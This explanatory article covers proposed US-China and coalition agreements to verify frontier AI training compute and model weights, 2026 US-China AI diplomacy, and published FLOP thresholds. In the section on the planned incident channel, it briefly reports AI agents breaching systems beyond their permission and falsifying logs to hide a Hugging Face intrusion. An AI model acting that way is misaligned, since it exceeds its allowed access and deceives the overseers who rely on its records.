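# Two-party and small-coalition agreements to verify frontier AI training compute and model weights

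## What these agreements would limit and why they need checking

Under proposed two-party and small-coalition agreements on frontier AI, two governments (usually the United States and China) or a small group of governments would limit the development of the most capable AI systems and check one another's compliance. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones across many tasks, the definition in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Supporters of such limits fear that unrestrained development could lead to catastrophic misuse, war between rivals, or systems that people can no longer control.

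As of early December 2026 no agreement between states limited the training of frontier models or controlled the models that result. There are proposals, some technical prototypes, and diplomacy at an early stage. (AI talks between Washington and Beijing came out of the presidents' summit in May 2026, but according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, only Beijing had announced them as a formal outcome when it wrote.)

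### Chips, training and weights

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that at first encode nothing useful. During training, a developer's chips run text and other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights to reduce that error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Anyone who has the trained weights, along with suitable software and chips, can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

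Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that many proposals use as a reference, has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on the arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them running at that speed for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), like other work in this field, uses "compute" for both the hardware and the number of operations.

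Training and inference use the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides one stock of chips among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. This shared use is the main difficulty for inspectors, because a hall of chips answering customers' questions can hold the same equipment as a hall training a forbidden model.

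Chips are still the most promising subject for a treaty. Frontier training needs huge numbers of them, and because they are physical objects, a government can count, seal or withhold them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because they are so easy to copy. Chips also come from very few places. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to fabricate them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data center.

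Chips that have already been sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Limiting chips is also only an indirect way to limit dangerous capabilities. As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a limit that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

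Model weights are stored in files that can be copied. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that creating the largest models of the time took tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Somebody with a copy of a large open model could modify it and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars. Some developers give their weights away. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma are families of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, alter and deploy with little if any oversight (*The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, The Wire China, 2026). Other developers guard their weights closely against theft. A state that steals its rival's weights has the model without using any compute to train it, so even a perfect audit of that state's training runs would not reveal that it has the model.

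Limits on training apply before a model exists, while controls on weights apply to a model that has already been built. Harack and colleagues favor putting most of the effort into the earlier stage, arguing that states bargain more successfully over the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than over power itself, such as tanks. That priority seems right, but it leaves the problem of controlling copies of finished models. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining strong security, to keep weights from leaving a data center, with close monitoring of that data center.

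### The rule, the check and the response

A bilateral agreement has two parties, and a multilateral one aims at broad or universal membership. A minilateral agreement falls between the two, including only the few states needed for its purpose and not opening to everyone from the start. States outside an agreement are non-parties. These labels are loose in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, measured in FLOP. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement signed by China and all the NATO states, more than thirty governments in total, with some non-parties keeping a much smaller but not negligible ability to build frontier models.

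Discussions of an "enforceable" AI treaty often conflate its rules, the checks on compliance, and the response to violations. A rule might prohibit any party from training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips and rerunning samples of the declared work. The response is what the other government does if inspectors find a hidden training run. These need separate treatment because an agreement can be strong on one and hopeless on another.

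*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors might establish that a model took fewer than a given number of operations without settling whether staying under that number makes anyone safer. The paper focuses on verification, which it places after a state declares what it is doing and before any enforcement. It cites a similar division in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies and then refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Koopmanschap and Barten also stop at detection and leave the response unspecified.

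Fred Iklé, then at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain anyway. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts how Iklé then sorted the possible military responses. "Restorative" measures put the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement. "Punitive" measures add new military spending meant to leave the violator worse off in the long run.

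Finke finds two accounts in the literature of how parties would respond to a violation of an AI agreement. In one, the violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as it might under most other treaties. In the other, the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Nobody has built the second arrangement, and Finke assumes the worse case, in which great powers face only minor material penalties and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under the treaty-law text that the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) reproduces, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to terminate or suspend it. Terminating a multilateral treaty on those grounds requires all the other parties to agree, although a party especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between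 itself and the violator.

### Why neither state wants to stop alone

Suppose two states lead in AI and each can either pause or advance. In Gan's version of the problem, each state most prefers to advance while the other pauses, since it then gains control that it would otherwise have to share or contest. Its second choice is for both to pause. Its third is for both to advance, because a race costs more and carries a higher risk of catastrophe. Its last choice is to pause while the other advances.

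Each state does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing brings the best outcome instead of the second best, and if the rival advances, it brings the third best instead of the worst. The two states therefore end up in a race, although both would prefer a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Baker and colleagues add that a state that pauses alone weakens its own industry and may still face the same hazards from its rival's systems.

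This argument depends on the ranking, which is an assumption about what governments want. Scher and Thiergart observe that the benefits of advanced AI go largely to whoever develops it, while the catastrophic risks fall on everybody. A government that thinks those risks are fairly low may therefore prefer to race, in which case there would be no agreement for inspectors to verify.

Where the ranking does hold, verification means that a state that advances in secret while its rival pauses can no longer be sure of the best outcome. It gets its lead if it goes undetected, but if the rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own program and the two are back in the race. With a high enough chance of discovery, keeping the pause is worth more than advancing in secret. The discovery must come before the advantage becomes decisive, and the rival must be willing to restart. In Gan's game it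 is willing, since it prefers even a dangerous race to waiting to lose.

Iklé would have objected that restarting is a restorative measure, and that such measures are weak deterrents because a cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even." His objection is weaker for a government that values the joint pause but is tempted by a lead, because it would lose the pause when the race resumed. It holds for a government that signed in bad faith and never valued the pause, which would lose nothing and could be deterred only by a punitive measure.

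Good monitoring makes a joint pause possible but does not ensure one. In Gan's game, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how many inspectors there are, because a state that expects its rival to advance still does best by advancing too. Monitoring also costs money, and each state will pay only up to what it gains from the pause.

States do not always insist on verification. Harack and colleagues note that governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. By contrast, they write, governments spent decades on the Chemical Weapons Convention, until they had solved the problem of verifying compliance. If governments come to think that a secret lead in AI could be decisive, they will presumably treat AI agreements more like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Verification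 also gives a government that is complying a way to show it.

### Checking with and without the other side's help

Unilateral verification relies on satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and doesn't need the permission of the state being checked. Sometimes it is enough. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century had no inspections because, as Harack and colleagues note, governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. In cooperative verification, the state being checked takes part by declaring its facilities, admitting inspectors, or letting the other side install instruments. Writers on the subject use two terms from computer security. The prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the verifier is the party trying to find out whether it does. In a two-way agreement, each government plays both roles.

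Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts with satellite images can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. These sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment, because an array of cooling towers is unusual for a modest building. At a site drawing a tenth as much power, the rooftop equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. The estimate relies on one open study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the sites. Intelligence agencies may do better.

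But locating a data center is easier than finding out what its chips are doing, and Baker and colleagues stress how far apart the two are. A photograph of the roof cannot distinguish training from inference. Secret intelligence might sometimes do so, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies with its "Yellow Rain" allegations about Soviet-backed chemical and biological attacks. In a coalition, an injured government may have to convince the other members before it acts, whereas in a two-party agreement it needs to convince only itself.

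Unilateral methods therefore mainly discourage false declarations, since a government that leaves a large site off its list runs the risk that the other side already has pictures of it. Verifying rules about training or weights also requires cooperative methods inside some of the most closely guarded buildings in either country. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but that five years of serious effort could change that. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the designs, but they think a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research and testing is done.

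Whether two rivals could make such an agreement work depends on several technical and diplomatic questions. How would they set a limit on training compute and account for the chips that could be used to exceed it? Can an inspector tell what a chip is doing without learning its owner's secrets? Can anyone show that a set of weights has not been copied? How long would a government have to act on a violation, and would that time shrink as both sides installed more chips?

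Gan, citing older work on cooperation between states, expects agreements to be easier to reach when there are few parties and they share a large stake. In a small group, a violation is also more likely to threaten every other member, which gives each of them a reason to respond. But with only two parties, just one government is left to respond to a violation, either party can end the agreement by leaving, and every other state with chips is outside it from the start.

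## Proposed agreements and what governments have agreed so far

People who design such agreements disagree about which countries must take part. Some want a deal between the United States and China alone. Others want those two governments to run a treaty that almost every country eventually joins. Other designs start without either superpower, or work through the few states able to make advanced chips. All of these are still only proposals. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to much less: a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and some spoken assurances.

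### A deal between two states

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the group's forecast from the year before, according to Semafor, humanity does not survive unchecked progress in AI. The group presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking) until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

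In the Plan A scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029 and then regulate frontier AI jointly. A contributor to the scenario calls this joint regime the linchpin of the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. AI keeps improving quickly under supervision through the early 2030s, until a verified pause begins in 2035. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary, places the pause at the point where models match human geniuses. Researchers then work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, before developers deploy millions of these models.

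In the scenario, the two governments control the supply of new chips and audit the data centers that hold them, called "whitesites", so in principle neither has to take the other's word. According to the same summary, this tracks 98.5 percent of chips, the necessary technology takes one or two years to develop, and the governments have about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted, the untracked 1.5 percent would be about 300,000, several times the tens of thousands that Harack and colleagues gave for training the largest models of 2025. Anyone using those chips for a secret training run would still have to gather and power them without being noticed.

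Plan A is slow only compared with the race it would replace. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses a version of the 2030s in which only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the middle of the decade. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue. It contrasts this with "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause that Plan A's designers considered but found inadequate. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), they doubt that anyone can prevent superintelligence permanently and think people can only delay it until the world is ready.

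The case for including just two parties is that each mainly fears the other. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, describes the bargain as giving both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without worrying that the rival is cutting corners and racing ahead. Every decision requires both governments to agree, and either can end the arrangement by withdrawing. The early critics Semafor mentions, who want AI to develop faster, reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, there is little reason to slow down, with or without China.

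### Two states in charge of a wider treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also puts the United States and China in charge, but Aaron Scher and colleagues think a deal between only those two countries would soon fail. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped.

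They therefore want every country to join. They expect most governments to follow once the two leading powers have signed, partly because of those powers' influence and partly because members would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stay out would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. The draft compares this to past interventions against states that broke arms control and nonproliferation agreements.

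An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its only initial members are the United States and China, which may later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council lets the agreement adapt faster because fewer governments must approve a change. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections. The draft also specifically provides for the United States and China to check compliance by their own means, so that neither has to rely entirely on an international inspectorate.

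The central rule forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations and requires approval for a range of smaller ones. More unusually, it also restricts research, because better algorithms would make the compute limit less effective. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and want to ban only work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. They think governments could check compliance because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers among them, and gather intelligence on their work. Interviews are less reliable than counting chips, because a data center has a fixed location and draws power, while a new training method can be known only to a few people.

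The agreement has no end date and lasts until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Conditions for lifting the restrictions could include years of demonstrated success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. With only two governments on the council, neither can outvote the other, so a dispute about whether the world had met these conditions would presumably leave the restrictions in place. The agreement might instead end because a government abandons it to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of doing so against the danger that someone else's secret project will succeed.

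They concede that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, cost industry and investors money, surrender the American lead and expose sensitive information to inspectors. It would also let governments surveil researchers and data centers, a power an authoritarian could abuse. They answer this last objection by arguing that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence. That reply seems fair only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon.

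Plan A and the MIRI draft differ most over when to stop. MIRI wants to halt development before anyone builds systems able to automate AI research. Plan A's pause would begin much later, when very capable models already exist. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on such models to solve alignment. They write that early human-level systems may be unable to solve it quickly and may not be aligned or controllable themselves, and that building more capable systems to do the job adds to the danger.

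This disagreement matters for inspectors because a late pause is harder to verify than an early one. MIRI's framework concentrates on training because, if the framework works, no model will exist that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Scher and colleagues point out that once such a model exists, governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. Inspectors would have to establish that nobody was training a forbidden successor and that nobody was misusing, copying or stealing the existing weights. However, a late pause would give the world years of benefits that MIRI's halt gives up, and perhaps more help with alignment.

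### Is the MIRI draft minilateral?

Under the MIRI draft, two states govern a multilateral coalition that grows to include as many countries as possible, so only its governance is minilateral. MIRI's estimate of how soon a third developer would catch up implies that an agreement limited to a small group would not be enough.

Membership also affects what happens after a violation. Under the default rules of treaty law, China could end a bilateral treaty on its own after a material American breach, but in a treaty with dozens of other members it would need them all to agree. Drafters can write different terms, and they would need to if two governments that control the council want to keep the simple remedies of a two-party deal.

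Finke's imagined agreement between China and the NATO states would have more than thirty members, so it would count as minilateral only in a loose sense, yet it would exclude many countries that MIRI wants to bring in. Readers can learn little from the label "minilateral" unless they also know who can vote, who can inspect, and whom the rules bind.

### Starting with middle powers or chip suppliers

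Neither design offers much to other countries that want to act before the United States and China do. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such countries begin without the superpowers. Members would agree to deter anyone from developing superintelligence. They would use trade restrictions to push other states to join and prepare protective measures against any state that pressed ahead alone. The superpowers would not have to cooperate at first, but the hope is that the disadvantages of staying outside would lead them to join.

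Under this plan, members could readily open their data centers to one another, since few of them have a frontier program to hide. But the developers most worth inspecting would be outside the coalition, which could monitor them only through satellites, intelligence and whatever their governments chose to reveal. The coalition's main strength would be its control over chip supply, because most of the bottleneck firms in chipmaking are in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which could all be members. It is unclear whether those governments would risk their largest industries and their security ties with Washington to restrain the United States.

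Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, would use the same supply chain for a different purpose. His 2025 paper, *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement. States would regulate frontier AI at home, and an International AI Agency would certify that their rules met a common standard. States without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members get access to something valuable that only a few suppliers can provide, and those suppliers do not need to persuade every government that AI is dangerous.

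The rule is a condition on trade, so it works only on states that need to buy. China is the hard case because, as President Trump said in November 2026, "China makes chips too" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The evidence is mixed on how much this weakens the rule. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that month that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under license, because China was building up its own chip industry. He also thought that industry was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An importer in that position might accept conditions today and refuse them a few years later.

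Governments already coordinate some export controls. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states, keep common lists of sensitive goods and technologies, though each decides for itself what to export. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules on chipmaking equipment after the United States had done so. These arrangements show that a few suppliers can act together. However, they only limit what others may buy, so participating governments give up sales but no part of their own AI programs. An agreement on frontier training would require a much larger sacrifice because it would restrict those programs.

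### Beijing, May 2026

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) does not mention AI in its account of the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, though it lists results as specific as the beef and poultry trade. It therefore does not support the claim, made on some websites, that the US and China signed an AI "safety pact" at the summit.

The story may have grown out of something Bessent said on television. Speaking from the sidelines of the summit on 14 May, he said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). On the Chinese side, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with helping to put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing,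 but the May summit produced only an intention to talk.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent and the US trade official Jamieson Greer met a team under Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. According to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), the US proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI "incidents" that threatened national security.

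China's Commerce Ministry later gave the fullest description of the arrangement. According to its statement, reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, He and Bessent set up the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks. The ministry counted an exchange during those September meetings as the first session, with the next due before the end of November. This arrangement gives the dialogue two senior officials who already meet often, but it also ties AI to trade relations. The two countries' trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and its collapse could easily end the AI talks too.

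President Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then published short, nearly identical texts on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, promised another exchange by November, and recorded an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese State Council's version, which makes the same commitments but calls the subject AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not mean that the two governments had opened talks specifically about superintelligence as MIRI or the AI Futures Project use the word.

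Neither passage mentions training compute, model weights, inspections or verification, and neither limits development. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. At most, the two governments agreed to establish a channel and keep talking.

Even the planned US-China hotline for AI incidents needs more work, because it is unclear what would trigger its use. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In recent examples, agents built with OpenAI models had penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government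 health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job.

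An incident channel also relies on the sender to tell the truth. The government that knows about an accident decides whether to report it and how much to disclose, and the receiving government has no right to inspect. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI agent that had escaped a company's control looked like a state attack. But it would not reveal that a government was secretly training a forbidden model, because that government would not report itself.

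Political conditions in September also did not favor a stronger agreement. LB.ua noted that the heads of the largest American AI companies had been calling for slower development of the most powerful models because of growing risks. Trump had asked the companies not to slow down. Before the summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterward, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

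This is how a government behaves when it would rather win a race than pause jointly, and in that case there is no agreement to verify. That preference depends partly on the size of the US lead over China, which is disputed. MIRI estimated about six months for a pause by the United States alone, perhaps half of Trump's lowest figure. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the September results may already be near the most that the relationship allows.

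### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went a little further, saying the coming presidential meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would bring the talks closer to model development, though comparing test methods does not require letting the other side run the tests. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

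The presidents met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session that month.

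Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails, the two of us," because AI "may be too super." KJZZ described this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. It reported that no details had followed about what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply them. Such a promise could equally lead to a limit on training or a shared list of good practices.

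The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments had not yet decided which operations count as major or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

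This is the closest thing announced in 2026 to a rule on what the two states may do with AI. But it governs only use in war, and would leave both states free to train models of any size. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector who found every chip and measured every training run would still not know whether an officer had read an AI system's recommendation before approving it.

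Competition over computing power continued throughout. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, and Beijing's readout did not mention chip controls (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). Such measures complicate a later agreement on training compute, which would require both governments to declare their advanced chips while the US is trying to keep those chips from China. They also give Washington something to trade. Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from the competition and said American companies had to keep their lead.

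The appendices to MIRI's draft set out a staged route that begins with confidence building and transparency and only later reaches the full treaty. McGuire described the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure in that sense. On a hopeful reading, the incident channel could count as the first step, but the next steps would have to include declarations of chips or training runs, which neither government had publicly offered.

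The two governments also differ publicly on who should take part. Trump's guardrails are for "the two of us," and VOA quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent has named topics on which the two might still agree bilaterally, including AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Each government has reason to want the other to succeed on those topics. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

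## Training compute: setting a limit and accounting for the chips

An agreement could limit how much computation is used to train a model, or how much any one site can perform. Inspectors verifying a limit on training must learn what a set of chips did over weeks or months. For a limit on a site's capacity, they only need to know which chips are there.

### What a limit would count

The broadest limit covers total training compute, which is all the operations in a training run. The usual estimate multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP/s, and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. The European Union's guidelines on its AI Act use this formula, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies it to each stage of training. Utilization is probably the easiest number to falsify. A developer who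 reports 30 percent when the true figure is 50 percent understates the total by two-fifths. An inspector who distrusts the reported figure can assume 100 percent to get an upper bound.

Inspectors can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of data it trained on. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, a standard approximation that *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) sets out. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 operations. This estimate doesn't use the hardware logs, so inspectors can compare it with the estimate from the logs and ask about any gap.

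A separate limit can apply to post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, post-training also includes any new training on a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 operations. The weights of many are public. A treaty might prevent anyone from improving those models much, though nobody can stop people from running them.

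Limits on FLOP/s, or on chips per site, cap computing capacity instead, which is calculated as the number of chips times their rated speed. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed that threshold.

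Chips also run faster when they calculate with shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed, so a treaty has to specify how each format counts. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains no allowance by switching to 8-bit.

### The published limits

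Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. In the table, "supervised" means monitoring in the MIRI draft and licensing in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

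| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training supervised above (FLOP) | Speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) | Speed supervised above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | none | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

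Prohibitions on training set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 would immediately end new frontier training. A limit of 10^27 would leave room for larger runs than today's. However, compute used in the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the same report, and at that pace a developer would go from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in roughly 17 months.

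A cluster running continuously at Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 H100s, would need just over three years to perform 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, it would need about four months. Both proposals prohibit a training run of that size, but Miotti's would also make it very slow to carry out in secret at a site that obeyed the speed limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its threshold is so low because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Developers' "scaling laws" predict how a model's error on text falls as compute rises, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and they don't translate a given error into what a model can do. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an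 unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake, and admits that even a threshold of 10^24 operations is a gamble.

The limit is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. The ban could therefore cover a lot of harmless work, so the draft lets its technical body make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control has set limits below existing levels before. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap dozens of capital ships.

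Domestic law already uses similar thresholds, but to impose duties on developers rather than to prohibit training. Under the EU's AI Act, training above 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports above a threshold until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that such rules relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. He also cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26. Regulators who want to single out the most advanced models have to raise the threshold as the frontier moves, whereas negotiators who want to keep a dangerous capability from ever appearing would have to lower it.

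### Sixteen chips for two years

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. Suppose an owner uses all 16 for a forbidden run, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 50 percent utilization, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The chips together perform

16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

To reach 10^24 operations they need

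10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 723 days.

MIRI rounds this to 730 days and notes that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be detected. The same 16 H100s would reach the 10^22 monitoring threshold in about a week. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross either threshold by accident.

The post-training limit is easier to break on hardware that nobody has to register. At 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, an owner with a copy of a strong open model could reach the limit of 10^23 operations in about 72 days.

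### A fixed limit loosens every year

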